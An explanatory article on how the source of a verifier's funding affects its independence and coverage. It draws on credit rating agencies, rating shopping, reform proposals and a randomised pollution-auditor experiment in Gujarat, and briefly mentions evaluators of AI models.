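# How the funding of verification services affects whether they can be trusted

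## Who can pay for a check, and why it matters

A verification service is an organisation or system that checks a claim, a file, a security or an AI model so that other people can rely on the result. Credit rating agencies tell investors how likely they think a borrower is to repay a bond. Fact-checkers check public statements. Content credentials, signed records attached to a photo or video, let people check where the file came from. A newer group of organisations tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Most people who rely on these checks pay nothing for them, and often the party being checked pays instead.

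American parents can look up a film's rating, such as PG-13 or R, for free. The raters work for a division of the Motion Picture Association, the film industry's trade body. Under the association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), fees from the producers and distributors who submit films fund that division. Each fee depends on the film's production cost and the submitting company's yearly income from distribution. The association has some safeguards against influence. Every rater must be a parent with no other tie to the entertainment industry, most raters stay anonymous, and the fees follow a uniform schedule, so a studio cannot offer more money for a milder rating. Even so, parents are relying on a service that gets all its income from the industry it rates.

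### Why users rarely pay

The obvious alternative is to charge the people who use the result, but information is hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot judge what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, and have no reason to pay once they have seen it. In *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017) start from Arrow's problem and add that the seller has no good way to stop people who did not pay from benefiting.

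Suppose 100 investors would each gain 5,000 dollars from knowing whether a bond is sound, and a proper check costs 100,000. The check is worth 500,000 to the group, but no single investor will buy it. If they try to split the cost at 1,000 each, an investor does better to keep the money, let the others pay and read a copy of the result. If enough of them reason this way, nobody checks the bond. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

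Until the mid-1970s, American credit rating agencies sold their opinions to subscribers. Lynch (2009) recounts in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* that as copying technology spread, the agencies found it harder to keep ratings from non-subscribers, and subscribers grew less willing to pay. After the railroad company Penn Central defaulted on 82 million dollars of debt, investors also began to demand ratings on new bonds, which gave bond sellers a reason to buy them. Meanwhile, securities were becoming more complex, and subscriptions no longer covered the cost of analysing them. By the time Lynch wrote, the companies and banks that issue securities supplied roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the American agencies' revenue, an arrangement called issuer-pays. The older investor-pays model survived mainly in a few small agencies.

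User fees are hard to collect, and they also give a seller of ratings a reason to want market prices to reveal as little as possible, because nobody buys information that the price already contains. Partly for this reason, Sangiorgi and Spatt conclude that issuer-pays has several advantages for market transparency, despite its conflict of interest.

So the money usually comes from somewhere else. Besides the checked party and the users, the payer may be a platform that wants help with what its members post, a donor, a government, or the holders of a crypto token whose value supports the checking. The options look similar in AI. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to build tests of AI models: governments build them, governments work with contractors, third parties build them with grants, or the AI companies build them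 themselves. The paper lists the conflict of interest in the last arrangement as one of the main difficulties.

Whoever pays for a check can affect the checker's independence and coverage. Independence is the checker's freedom to reach and publish a finding that the payer dislikes without losing income, access or future work. Coverage is the range of claims, products, languages, firms or risks that get checked. A service can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a fact-checker under no outside pressure may still ignore most of the world's languages because nobody funds work in them.

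Who pays can also affect what a single rating covers. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models a firm whose value depends on its underlying quality and on the effort of an insider, such as a founder, who may have to sell shares before that effort produces results. Investors buy ratings to trade profitably. They can already work out how hard the insider will try, so the rating they pay for measures only underlying quality. The firm prefers a rating that also measures effort, because the share price will then reward that effort. Both ratings can be honest, since they measure different things. In this model, the rating that is most informative about the firm's value also leads the insider to make the least effort. This is an argument for letting the checked party pay, though so far only a theoretical one.

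### When leniency pays

Consider a checker that has found a problem and must decide whether to report it. Honesty may cost it the client. Leniency may cost it its reputation, if anyone finds out. Let q be the chance that honesty loses the client, V the future income from that client, d the chance that leniency comes to light, and R the loss that would follow. The checker gains by being lenient when

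q × V > d × R

In another example with invented figures, a client is worth 1 million dollars in future fees, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it leaves after a bad report. If the checker is lenient, there is a 5 per cent chance that it is exposed, which would cost it 4 million. Honesty therefore costs the checker 300,000 on average, and leniency costs it 200,000. The checker is on average 100,000 better off being lenient, even though a scandal would cost it four times what the client is worth.

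The inequality simplifies a result that Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) derived for rating agencies in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In their model, an agency receives a private, imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, then writes a report. The issuer sees the report first and decides whether to buy it. No issuer would buy a bad report, so the agency earns a rating fee only if it reports that the investment is good. If that report is false and the investment later defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore inflates its rating whenever the fee exceeds e × p × R, where e is the accuracy of its signal, p is the chance that a bad investment defaults and R is the value of its future profits. In the notation above, q equals 1, V is the fee, and d is e × p. If the signal is right 80 per cent of the time and a bad investment has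 a one in four chance of default, the risk of exposure is 20 per cent, so the agency will issue a false rating for any fee above a fifth of its future profits.

In the model, some investors take ratings at face value. The more of them there are, the more a good rating is worth to the issuer and the more the agency can charge for it. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more rating inflation in booms, when fewer investors check investments themselves and agencies run less risk to their reputations. They also assume that a default always reveals that the agency lied, which they admit is somewhat extreme. A real agency can blame bad luck or a faulty model, so the true d is probably lower than theirs.

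Rating agencies have long answered that R is enormous. Standard & Poor's, one of the three dominant agencies, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002 that its ratings business was "wholly dependent on continued market confidence". Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* supports this with a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) finds that the defence holds only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency in the model is sometimes too lax, and when its reputation is good enough it inflates every time, because a trusted name makes an inflated rating worth buying.

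The four quantities also give a way to judge remedies. Suppose that somebody other than the client assigns the checker, and q falls from 30 per cent to 2 per cent. Honesty would then cost the checker an expected 20,000, against 200,000 for leniency, so the checker would no longer be tempted to be lenient. Pooled funds, in which a separate body collects the money and assigns the work, rely on this effect, but the checker still has a reason to please that body.

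Spreading income over more clients lowers V. If the client in the example supplied 200,000 dollars of future income instead of 1 million, honesty would cost the checker 60,000 and it would have no reason to be dishonest. Standard & Poor's has made this argument, saying that no issuer or group of issuers accounts for more than 2 per cent of its annual rating revenue. Lynch doubts that this settles much. Two per cent is still a lot of money, and an agency known for strictness may lose many small clients at once. In the example, if four similar clients left along with the first, V would be back at 1 million. There can also be fewer clients than there appear to be. In a sample of deals built on subprime mortgages, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that 12 arrangers (the banks that put such deals together) accounted for 80 per cent of the business.

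Re-checking raises d, the chance of exposure. If a second team repeats enough of the work to raise it from 5 to 20 per cent, the expected cost of leniency rises to 800,000. A much smaller increase would be enough here, since leniency stops being profitable at 7.5 per cent. But this depends on exposure costing the checker 4 million. Where users don't react to a scandal, or have no other checker to turn to, R is small and catching the checker changes little.

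Adding competition to remedy a small R has an ambiguous effect. Sangiorgi and Spatt note that a rival gives each agency a reason to guard its relative standing. But a rival drives down fees, and an agency that expects thinner profits has less to lose by sacrificing its reputation now. A rival also makes it easier for an unhappy client to leave, which raises q.

### Rating shopping

Published results can favour the payer even when every checker is honest, because the payer can seek opinions from several checkers and hire the most favourable one. This is called rating shopping. Suppose that honest raters each wrongly call a bad bond good 20 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. An issuer that can consult three of them, and publish only an opinion it likes, will get at least one good rating for the bond 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³).

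The effect shrinks as checkers become more accurate. If raters err one time in twenty, the same issuer succeeds about 14 per cent of the time. Shopping should therefore be worst for complicated products, where honest experts disagree most.

Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on", in remarks quoted by Bolton and colleagues. He added that the market does not learn which agencies looked at a deal and failed to get the job. Investors who take the single published rating at face value cannot draw the conclusions they could if they knew that two other agencies had seen the bond and published no rating. Bolton and colleagues therefore find that, for a given level of honesty among the raters, two agencies can serve investors worse than one, since the second opinion gives the issuer another rating to choose from.

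Shopping and leniency need different remedies, although to outsiders both look like inflated ratings. Replacing a lenient checker with a strict one does not stop issuers from selecting the most favorable rating. Sangiorgi and Spatt observe that the bias from this selection would disappear if the issuer or the agency had to disclose every preliminary rating. Bolton and colleagues would combine such disclosure with payment before the agency proposes a rating, so that the fee no longer depends on the rating. They concede that an agency paid regardless of its rating has less reason to work hard at getting it right. Even Cole and Cooley, who trust reputation to keep the ratings themselves sound, accept that some distortion will remain as long as those who buy ratings don't have to disclose them.

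### Four powers of a payer

Leniency and shopping both depend on what the payer is able to do, and the size of the payment is a poor guide to that. Four powers matter most:

- **Choosing the checker.** A client that can take its business elsewhere is the source of q in the model. Without a choice of checkers there is also no shopping.
- **Setting the fee.** Rating agencies have list prices but may renegotiate them with regular customers, which gives a frequent client something to bargain with.
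- **Granting access.** Issuers often hand rating agencies information that the public does not have. When an agency rates a bond uninvited, it has only public information to go on.
- **Controlling publication.** A payer that can bury a bad result does not need the checker to change it.

A film producer in the United States has few of these powers. There is only one rating board, its fee follows the schedule, and it issues no rating until it has viewed the completed film. Members of the Motion Picture Association must submit the films they intend for American cinemas and cannot show them there unrated. A producer outside the association has some control over publication because it can decline the rating and release the film without one. A bond issuer in the years before the 2008 financial crisis had far more power. It could choose among agencies, negotiate the fee, supply private information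 and decline to buy a rating it disliked.

A party can also have power over a check without paying for it. For example, an AI developer that pays an outside evaluator nothing can still decide which version of a model the evaluator sees and for how long.

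## Credit ratings paid for by bond issuers

John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909 and sold his ratings to investors in a printed book. Readers paid for the ratings for about sixty years, until Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in July 1974.

The usual explanations for the switch to charging issuers are cheap photocopying, Penn Central's collapse in 1970, and regulation. According to Moreau (2007), American federal and state authorities used ratings in the 1930s to control what banks could invest in, and financial authorities revived and extended the practice from the early 1970s. If rules push investors towards rated bonds, an issuer has a reason to buy a rating even if nobody trusts it.

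The dates do not establish why the agencies began charging issuers. The best-known rule of the second wave, which tied the capital of securities brokers to ratings, came in 1975, after both agencies had switched. It may help to explain why issuers kept paying, but it cannot have started the practice. Photocopying affected both agencies, yet S&P switched four years after Moody's. The Penn Central collapse fits the timing of Moody's switch best, but it does not explain S&P's delay.

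Regulation also makes the value of modern ratings hard to measure. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out that ratings could move bond markets even if they conveyed no information, because rules and investment mandates refer to them.

### The switch of 1974

S&P began charging bond issuers in July 1974, four years after Moody's. During those four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, while both rated many of the same bonds, so comparing their ratings is close to an experiment. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were on average lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Afterward, the difference disappeared.

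Moody's ratings serve as the benchmark. If S&P had become more generous because company finances were improving, or because raters in general were relaxing their standards, Moody's ratings should have risen too, and the gap between the two agencies' ratings should have remained.

S&P's ratings rose slightly, by about 20 per cent of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer 51,000 dollars a year in 1974, or about 222,000 in 2010 dollars. Those figures imply a typical bond of around 51 million dollars.

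S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees, or that had lower credit quality, so the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had moved to a more generous scale for all bonds, ratings should also have risen for strong companies that paid small fees.

The comparison cannot rule out some other change at S&P in the same months, such as a new way of assessing weak companies. It also cannot show which agency had been right before 1974. S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying. Bonsall (2014) makes a similar argument in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, which examines both agencies' switches. A company that signs a contract with an agency has more reason to share nonpublic information, so its rating may rise because the agency has learned something good. Bonsall found that the more optimistic issuer-paid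 ratings predicted higher future profits. After the switches, the issuer-paid agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies that investors paid.

Both explanations could be partly true. Upgrades for weak companies fit either one, because these companies gain most from a flattering rating and private information matters most in rating them. The link with expected fees is harder to explain by private information alone. The switch is good evidence that the source of the money changed S&P's ratings, but much weaker evidence that the ratings became less accurate as a result.

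### Consulting fees in India

One way to tell whether a high rating reflects flattery or better information is to see whether the company later defaults. Since 2010 the Indian securities regulator has required rating agencies, including the local affiliates of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, to disclose which issuers also pay them for other services, such as advice on managing risk. In *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, Baghai and Becker (2018) used these disclosures to study 7,083 firms from 2010 to 2015, 473 of which bought such services at some point.

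Firms that bought other services from a rating agency had ratings about three notches higher than firms that did not, after adjusting for industry. (A notch is the smallest step on the scale, such as from A to A+.) Much of that gap may exist because larger and more profitable firms buy more consulting and also merit higher ratings. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same firm in the same year. An agency that also sold the firm other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than the agencies that did not, and the difference grew with the amount the firm paid.

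Even a third of a notch can be important, because ratings matter most at certain thresholds. Indian insurers that sell pensions, for example, may count only bonds rated AA- or better towards part of their portfolios. Baghai and Becker found that the paid agency was about one notch more generous to firms that had split ratings and that another agency had placed just below an important threshold. They advise caution about this result because they selected these firms by their ratings, which are also what the study was trying to explain.

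Default rates support the same conclusion. Among firms with the same rating, those that paid for other services were about one percentage point more likely to default within a year, against an average default rate of 3.8 per cent. Default rates also rose with the amount paid, although this link weakened in the strictest comparison. For firms below investment grade (rated under BBB-), the estimated gap was about 12 percentage points, but it is based on fewer than fifty observations of paying clients and is very imprecise.

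These results count against the idea that paying clients get better ratings because the agency knows more about them. If the agency had discovered hidden strengths, its clients should have defaulted less often than their ratings implied. Firms may also use the consulting work to learn how to game the agency's models. Baghai and Becker cannot distinguish this from an agency knowingly selling better ratings, but they think the difference matters little to someone relying on the rating. Their main comparison also depends on firms with several raters, which supply only 19 per cent of the observations. However, the agencies already knew they would have to disclose these payments, which may have made them more careful.

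### Shopping and the mortgage securities of 2008

The complex mortgage-backed securities that failed around 2008 are the best-known case of rating shopping. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020) quotes a study which found that, outside the top AAA grade, losses were much higher on slices with a single rating than on slices with several, as one would expect if banks had dropped the less favourable ratings. Lenient agencies added to the problem. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2020) cites research showing that agencies gave higher ratings than their own models supported when they faced competition, and gave more optimistic ratings to large clients.

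Companies also shop for ratings on ordinary bonds. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* finds that an agency is more likely to rate a company's new bond if the agency tends to rate that company generously. The pattern is strongest for bonds with only one rating. Issuers also often hold back a less favourable rating until they have sold the bond. Shopping therefore affects which agencies' ratings investors see before buying, as well as how high those ratings are, and the ratings they miss are disproportionately low.

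### Loans whose interest depends on the rating

In February 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle with the US Department of Justice over its ratings of these products, and Moody's paid $864 million in January 2017. Both acknowledged that they had not followed their own standards, and both renewed their commitment to the quality of their ratings. By then the market for the riskiest mortgage securities had almost vanished, so nobody could use it to check whether the agencies had changed. In the 2025 version of their paper, Herpfer and Maturana instead studied bank loans whose interest rate rises when an agency downgrades the borrower.

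Walt Disney took out such a loan in 2005, a credit line of $2.25 billion. The interest rate was 0.13 percentage points above a benchmark if Disney was rated A+ or A, and 0.14 points above it if Disney was rated A-. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a downgrade from A to A- could have cost it $225,000 a year. An agency that looks only at credit risk should ignore this difference.

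Herpfer and Maturana studied 1,988 loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. When a downgrade would have raised a borrower's interest rate by about 0.12 percentage points more (one standard deviation), rating agencies were 0.67 percentage points less likely to downgrade that borrower in a given quarter. Agencies downgraded only 2.6 per cent of borrowers in an average quarter, so the likelihood of a downgrade fell by about 26 per cent. When they did downgrade, they took about 155 days longer. They were most reluctant to downgrade when their own rating determined the interest rate, and when the borrower was likely to bring them more business.

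Ratings shopping cannot easily explain this, because the downgrades came after the loan had begun and the comparison follows the same borrower over time. Borrowers with more to lose from a downgrade might have been better at hiding bad news, so Herpfer and Maturana examined the collapse in commodity prices in 2014 and 2015, when oil and mining companies were visibly in trouble. Agencies still concentrated their downgrades on companies whose interest would rise only a little as a result. In loans that tied interest to accounting ratios instead of ratings, a steeper interest penalty did not make downgrades rarer.

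An agency might also hold back from a downgrade because it fears pushing a struggling company towards default. That motive would be kinder, though the agencies' own guidelines forbid it. It would not explain why agencies would upgrade a company sooner when the upgrade saves it money. Herpfer and Maturana found some evidence that agencies do this, but it was weaker than the evidence on downgrades.

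The link between the cost of a downgrade and its likelihood was as strong after S&P's settlement as before it. The data stop at the end of 2016, seven quarters after S&P's settlement and before Moody's, so a slow improvement might not show up in them. But the pattern also changed little from 2001 to 2016, through the financial crisis and the threat of lawsuits that followed it.

Some lenders seem to know about the problem. Banks' interest margins above the benchmark were about 6 per cent higher when the average cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. Those who bought such loans from the banks appeared to demand less of this compensation. The finding about buyers rests on only 75 loans with market prices, but it suggests that the people who know least about how the ratings came about bear the cost.

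### What happens when investors pay

If issuers can buy leniency by paying for ratings, the obvious remedy is for investors to pay again. This idea had wide appeal after the big issuer-paid agencies kept Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers at investment grade until days before their bankruptcies. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* lists these failures among the grounds for tighter regulation. Most research on investor-paid ratings concerns Egan-Jones, a small American firm that sold its ratings to subscribers. In 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave it the official status that lets regulated investors use its ratings.

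Egan-Jones's early record looked good. An earlier study found that it responded faster than Moody's to changing conditions and treated good and bad news more evenly, as Fazeli (2020) notes in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*. But the investors who subscribe to ratings have interests of their own. American insurance companies, which hold more than 30 per cent of the country's investment-grade corporate bonds, must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings. Among bonds with the same rating, they prefer those with higher yields. An insurer would therefore like a high rating on a high-yielding bond, even if the yield is high because the bond is risky.

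One agency's rating can change how much capital an insurer must hold. When three or more agencies rate a bond, the rules for insurers use the second-lowest rating. Suppose S&P rates a bond BB+, just below investment grade, and Moody's rates it one notch higher, at the equivalent of BBB-. If Egan-Jones also rates it BB+, the bond counts as BB+ and an insurer must hold 4.60 dollars of capital for every 100 dollars invested. If Egan-Jones rates it BBB-, the bond counts as investment grade and the requirement falls to 1.30 dollars. On a holding of 10 million dollars, the higher rating frees 330,000 dollars of capital.

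Fazeli tested whether Egan-Jones favoured bonds with higher yields between 2013 and 2015. After allowing for many characteristics of the bond and its issuer, bonds in the top quarter by yield were more likely to get a better rating from Egan-Jones than bonds in the bottom quarter. The effect was stronger near the investment-grade line, where a better rating would help insurers most, and it did not appear in Moody's ratings. However, Fazeli used the rules subscribers faced to infer what they wanted, and did not observe which bonds they held. Egan-Jones may instead have thought that the market was overestimating the risk of some bonds.

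In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for misstatements in its application for official status. The firm had said that it did not know whether subscribers held long positions, which gain when a security rises in price, or short positions, which gain when it falls. But the SEC had evidence that staff knew some clients' positions, and that on at least three occasions somebody passed this information to Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst.

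In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li describe an experiment testing whether knowing a client's position could affect a rating. They gave graduate business students the output of a credit rating model and told them whether an important client was long or short in the company. The students gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ratings when it was short, so an investor-paid rating can err in either direction. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated, and so more likely to notice an inaccurate rating. Business students are not professional analysts with careers to protect, but the experiment isolates a motive that researchers can only infer from market data.

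*Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares the results of the two payment models more directly. S&P's issuer-paid ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's investor-paid ratings. Fitch's ratings, which issuers also pay for, were less strict than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate. According to the analyst Klement's summary, S&P warned of more of the coming defaults than Egan-Jones for any given number of false alarms, over both one year and three years.

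Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often than the issuer-paid agencies and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but it was also more likely to reverse its changes. The market reacted more strongly to rating changes by issuer-paid agencies. Because Egan-Jones was the only investor-paid agency in the comparison, these differences may reflect its size or skill as much as its source of income. Even so, Qin and Zhou give little reason to expect that changing who pays would by itself make ratings stricter or more accurate.

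Egan-Jones, which critics of issuer payment had held up as the alternative, has since taken on issuer-paid work too, particularly ratings of privately placed debt. It now has conflicts of interest from being paid by both issuers and investors.

### The case for letting issuers pay

Mandel, writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defends issuer payment mainly by arguing that it lets agencies publish their ratings. Investors, journalists and academics can then examine the ratings every day, and the agencies know that investigators will review their decisions after the next crisis. A subscription agency must withhold its ratings from nonsubscribers, so fewer outsiders can check them.

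Public ratings also matter to people who never buy a bond. Of the 14 trillion dollars of American corporate bonds in 2019, households and nonprofits held less than 7 per cent directly. Most people own bonds through funds and insurance companies, which have their own reasons to understate the risks they are taking. Ratings help savers and regulators monitor them. If the funds and insurers paid for the ratings, savers would again be relying on a check paid for by the companies being checked. Mandel expects funds and insurers to want cautious ratings when they buy a bond, because these lower its price, and to want downgrades delayed once they own it.

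Another argument for issuer payment is that it widens coverage. A company that wants to borrow can pay for a rating before many investors have heard of it. A subscription agency has more reason to concentrate on bonds its subscribers already hold, and fewer resources for the rest. There are also fewer large investors than issuers, so a subscription agency could depend more heavily on each client. *Dealers should pay for credit ratings*, an opinion piece from the news outlet GlobalCapital that is otherwise critical of issuer payment, concedes that the issuer's bias is at least in one known direction.

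Mandel also argues that ratings remained informative even in the markets that collapsed. Among mortgage-related securities that S&P and Moody's had rated by 2006, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the following ten years. This shows that the agencies could rank the securities by risk, but the ratings could still have been too high. An agency that rated every security three notches too high would produce the same ranking, and a pension fund that bought only AAA securities would take on more risk than it intended.

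His case on ratings shopping is stronger. Most buyers want ratings from more than one agency, which limits what an issuer gains by finding a single generous one. Investors also demand higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings. The agencies' defenders see this as a sign that reputation works. Bonsall and colleagues make a similar argument in a later study. In Penn State's account of it, Bonsall says agencies act responsibly "because they have a reputation to maintain". Herpfer and Maturana's evidence suggests that this protection works better for informed lenders than for later buyers.

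In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that issuer payment encourages inflated ratings but thinks that removing it would not produce good ones. His evidence is S&P's conduct after the market for subprime mortgage securities shut down. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none after that. S&P had no new subprime deals to win and was under intense public scrutiny, so it had strong reasons to correct its old ratings.

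S&P was slow to downgrade bonds that were heading for losses. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 bonds in a widely followed group would lose at least some of their principal. S&P still rated 96 of them investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, the analysts named 257 bonds that they expected to lose everything, and all 257 eventually did. S&P still rated 39 of those investment grade at the time. Lucas, who wrote some of the UBS research, concludes that S&P had become bad at credit analysis after decades of making money without being good at it.

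The test is imperfect because the banks that had sold subprime bonds could still bring S&P other business, and because a mass downgrade would have meant admitting that the original ratings were wrong when lawsuits were likely. But the case shows that inflated ratings can persist after the fees that first encouraged them have stopped. Lucas proposes keeping issuer payment but requiring agencies to balance it with income from selling credit research to investors, who would stop buying if the research were poor.

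### Attempts at reform

In May 2010 the US Senate approved an amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis. The amendment, by Senator Al Franken, would have had a board overseen by the SEC, instead of the issuer, choose the agency that gave each new structured product (a security built from a pool of loans or other debts) its first rating. The issuer would still have paid, but it could no longer have rewarded a lenient agency with the next deal.

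Negotiators from the Senate and the House of Representatives dropped the amendment. The final law required the SEC to study the idea and let it decide whether a system of assignment was necessary. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and never created the board. Also in 2012, the Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, identified seven alternative ways of paying for ratings, several of them untried. An SEC advisory committee was still discussing the question in 2019 and 2020.

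Mandel sets out the main objections to assignment. An agency that gets work at random, for a fixed fee, has little reason to do more than an average job. The board could give more work to agencies with better records, but judging a record fairly takes a full credit cycle of booms and defaults. Somebody also has to decide which agencies may take part, and if a government body does, an agency that downgrades the government's debt may fear losing its place. Researchers have tested random assignment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, but there has been no comparable trial with rating agencies.

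Franken's plan was also limited to first ratings of structured products, so it would not have affected the downgrades of ordinary companies that Herpfer and Maturana studied.

The SEC instead tried to reduce the hired agency's information advantage. Its Rule 17g-5 requires arrangers of structured products to give other rating agencies the same data they give the agency they hire. A rival could then publish its own rating and expose an inflated one. But the rule provides no money for this work, so it has the same free-rider problem as subscriptions. GlobalCapital called it a "damp squib" because agencies had little interest in rating deals for free.

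Another part of the rule, added in 2009, forbids an agency from rating a product it helped design. Baghai and Becker doubt that this changes much, because it is hard to separate forbidden advice from the ordinary feedback an issuer gets during the rating process. They suggest that issuers or agencies disclose what each client pays for ratings and for other services. American companies already make similar disclosures about their auditors.

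The European Union chose rotation. Some of the reasoning is in *Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings* (2011), which found that average ratings rise the longer a company stays with an agency, and that better credit quality does not seem to explain the rise. Companies may be learning to game the agency, or the agency may be becoming more reluctant to upset them. If the relationship must end on a fixed date, an agency has less future income to protect by being lenient.

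Under Regulation 462/2013, an agency may rate an issuer's re-securitisations (securities built from other securitised debt) for no more than four years before it has to take a break. The European Commission had proposed making issuers rotate agencies for a much wider range of ratings, but lawmakers confined the requirement to this one product and exempted small agencies. The issuer still chooses the next agency, so it can still shop for a favourable rating. Re-securitisations had largely disappeared after the crisis, and issuers can keep the same agency indefinitely for nearly everything else that European agencies rate.

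## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment that changed who paid the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists ran a two-year trial of randomly assigned pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They worked with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and describe the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For about half the plants in the study, they changed who chose the auditor, who paid, and who checked the auditor's work. They then measured how honestly the auditors reported and how much the plants polluted.

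### Readings just below the limit

Gujarat's audits began after farmers sued the state in 1995 over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, helped fund the experiment.) In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state pollution control board.

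As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years and could lose their certification for false reports. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the plant still chose the next auditor. The European Union later required a less strict form of this rotation for a few credit ratings.

Plants, auditors and the board all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants under this system reported paying about 24,000 on average, and a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (200 to 300 dollars). At those prices many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements. In their report to 3ie, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) add that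 many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

To find out how false the reports were, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. They called these visits back-checks.

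The results for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, illustrate the method. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93 per cent of plants met it, and 73 per cent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. That clustering looks suspicious, but honest readings could also produce it. A plant that wants to spend as little as possible on cleaning its smoke will aim just below the limit, and regulators who are close to industry might set the limit at a level most plants can just meet.

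In either case the back-checks should also have bunched just below the limit, but only 19 per cent fell in that band and 59 per cent were over the limit. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Apparently it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to measure, even when the true reading would have made the client look better. Across all the pollutants, 56 per cent of back-check readings met the legal limits, and the share in the auditors' reports was 29 percentage points higher.

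### The new system

The study covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to accept. More certified auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, so each received plants in proportion to its capacity.

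The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was the same whatever the report said. The researchers set it at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.

The engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but got no warning of a visit. In the first year the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy, though auditors may have expected to lose their place in the scheme if they did badly.

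In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check, then put the differences on a common scale and averaged them. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

### What changed

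Late in the second year, the colleges back-checked plants under both systems. False reports of compliance were 23 percentage points, or 81 per cent, less common under the new system. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system still placed 39 per cent of their particulate matter readings just below the limit, while the back-checks found only 14 per cent there.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, which let Duflo and colleagues compare reports from the same firm. A reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. The same firms reported differently depending on how they had got the job, so the difference was not simply due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

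The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of bond ratings before and after S&P's switch in 1974. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups of plants differed in some other important way. The back-checks also gave the researchers a nearly accurate measure of each plant's pollution to compare with the auditor's report, whereas checking bond ratings would have meant waiting to see which bonds defaulted.

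Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network J-PAL, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping their highest readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers think those readings were genuine because the plants had a history of violations.

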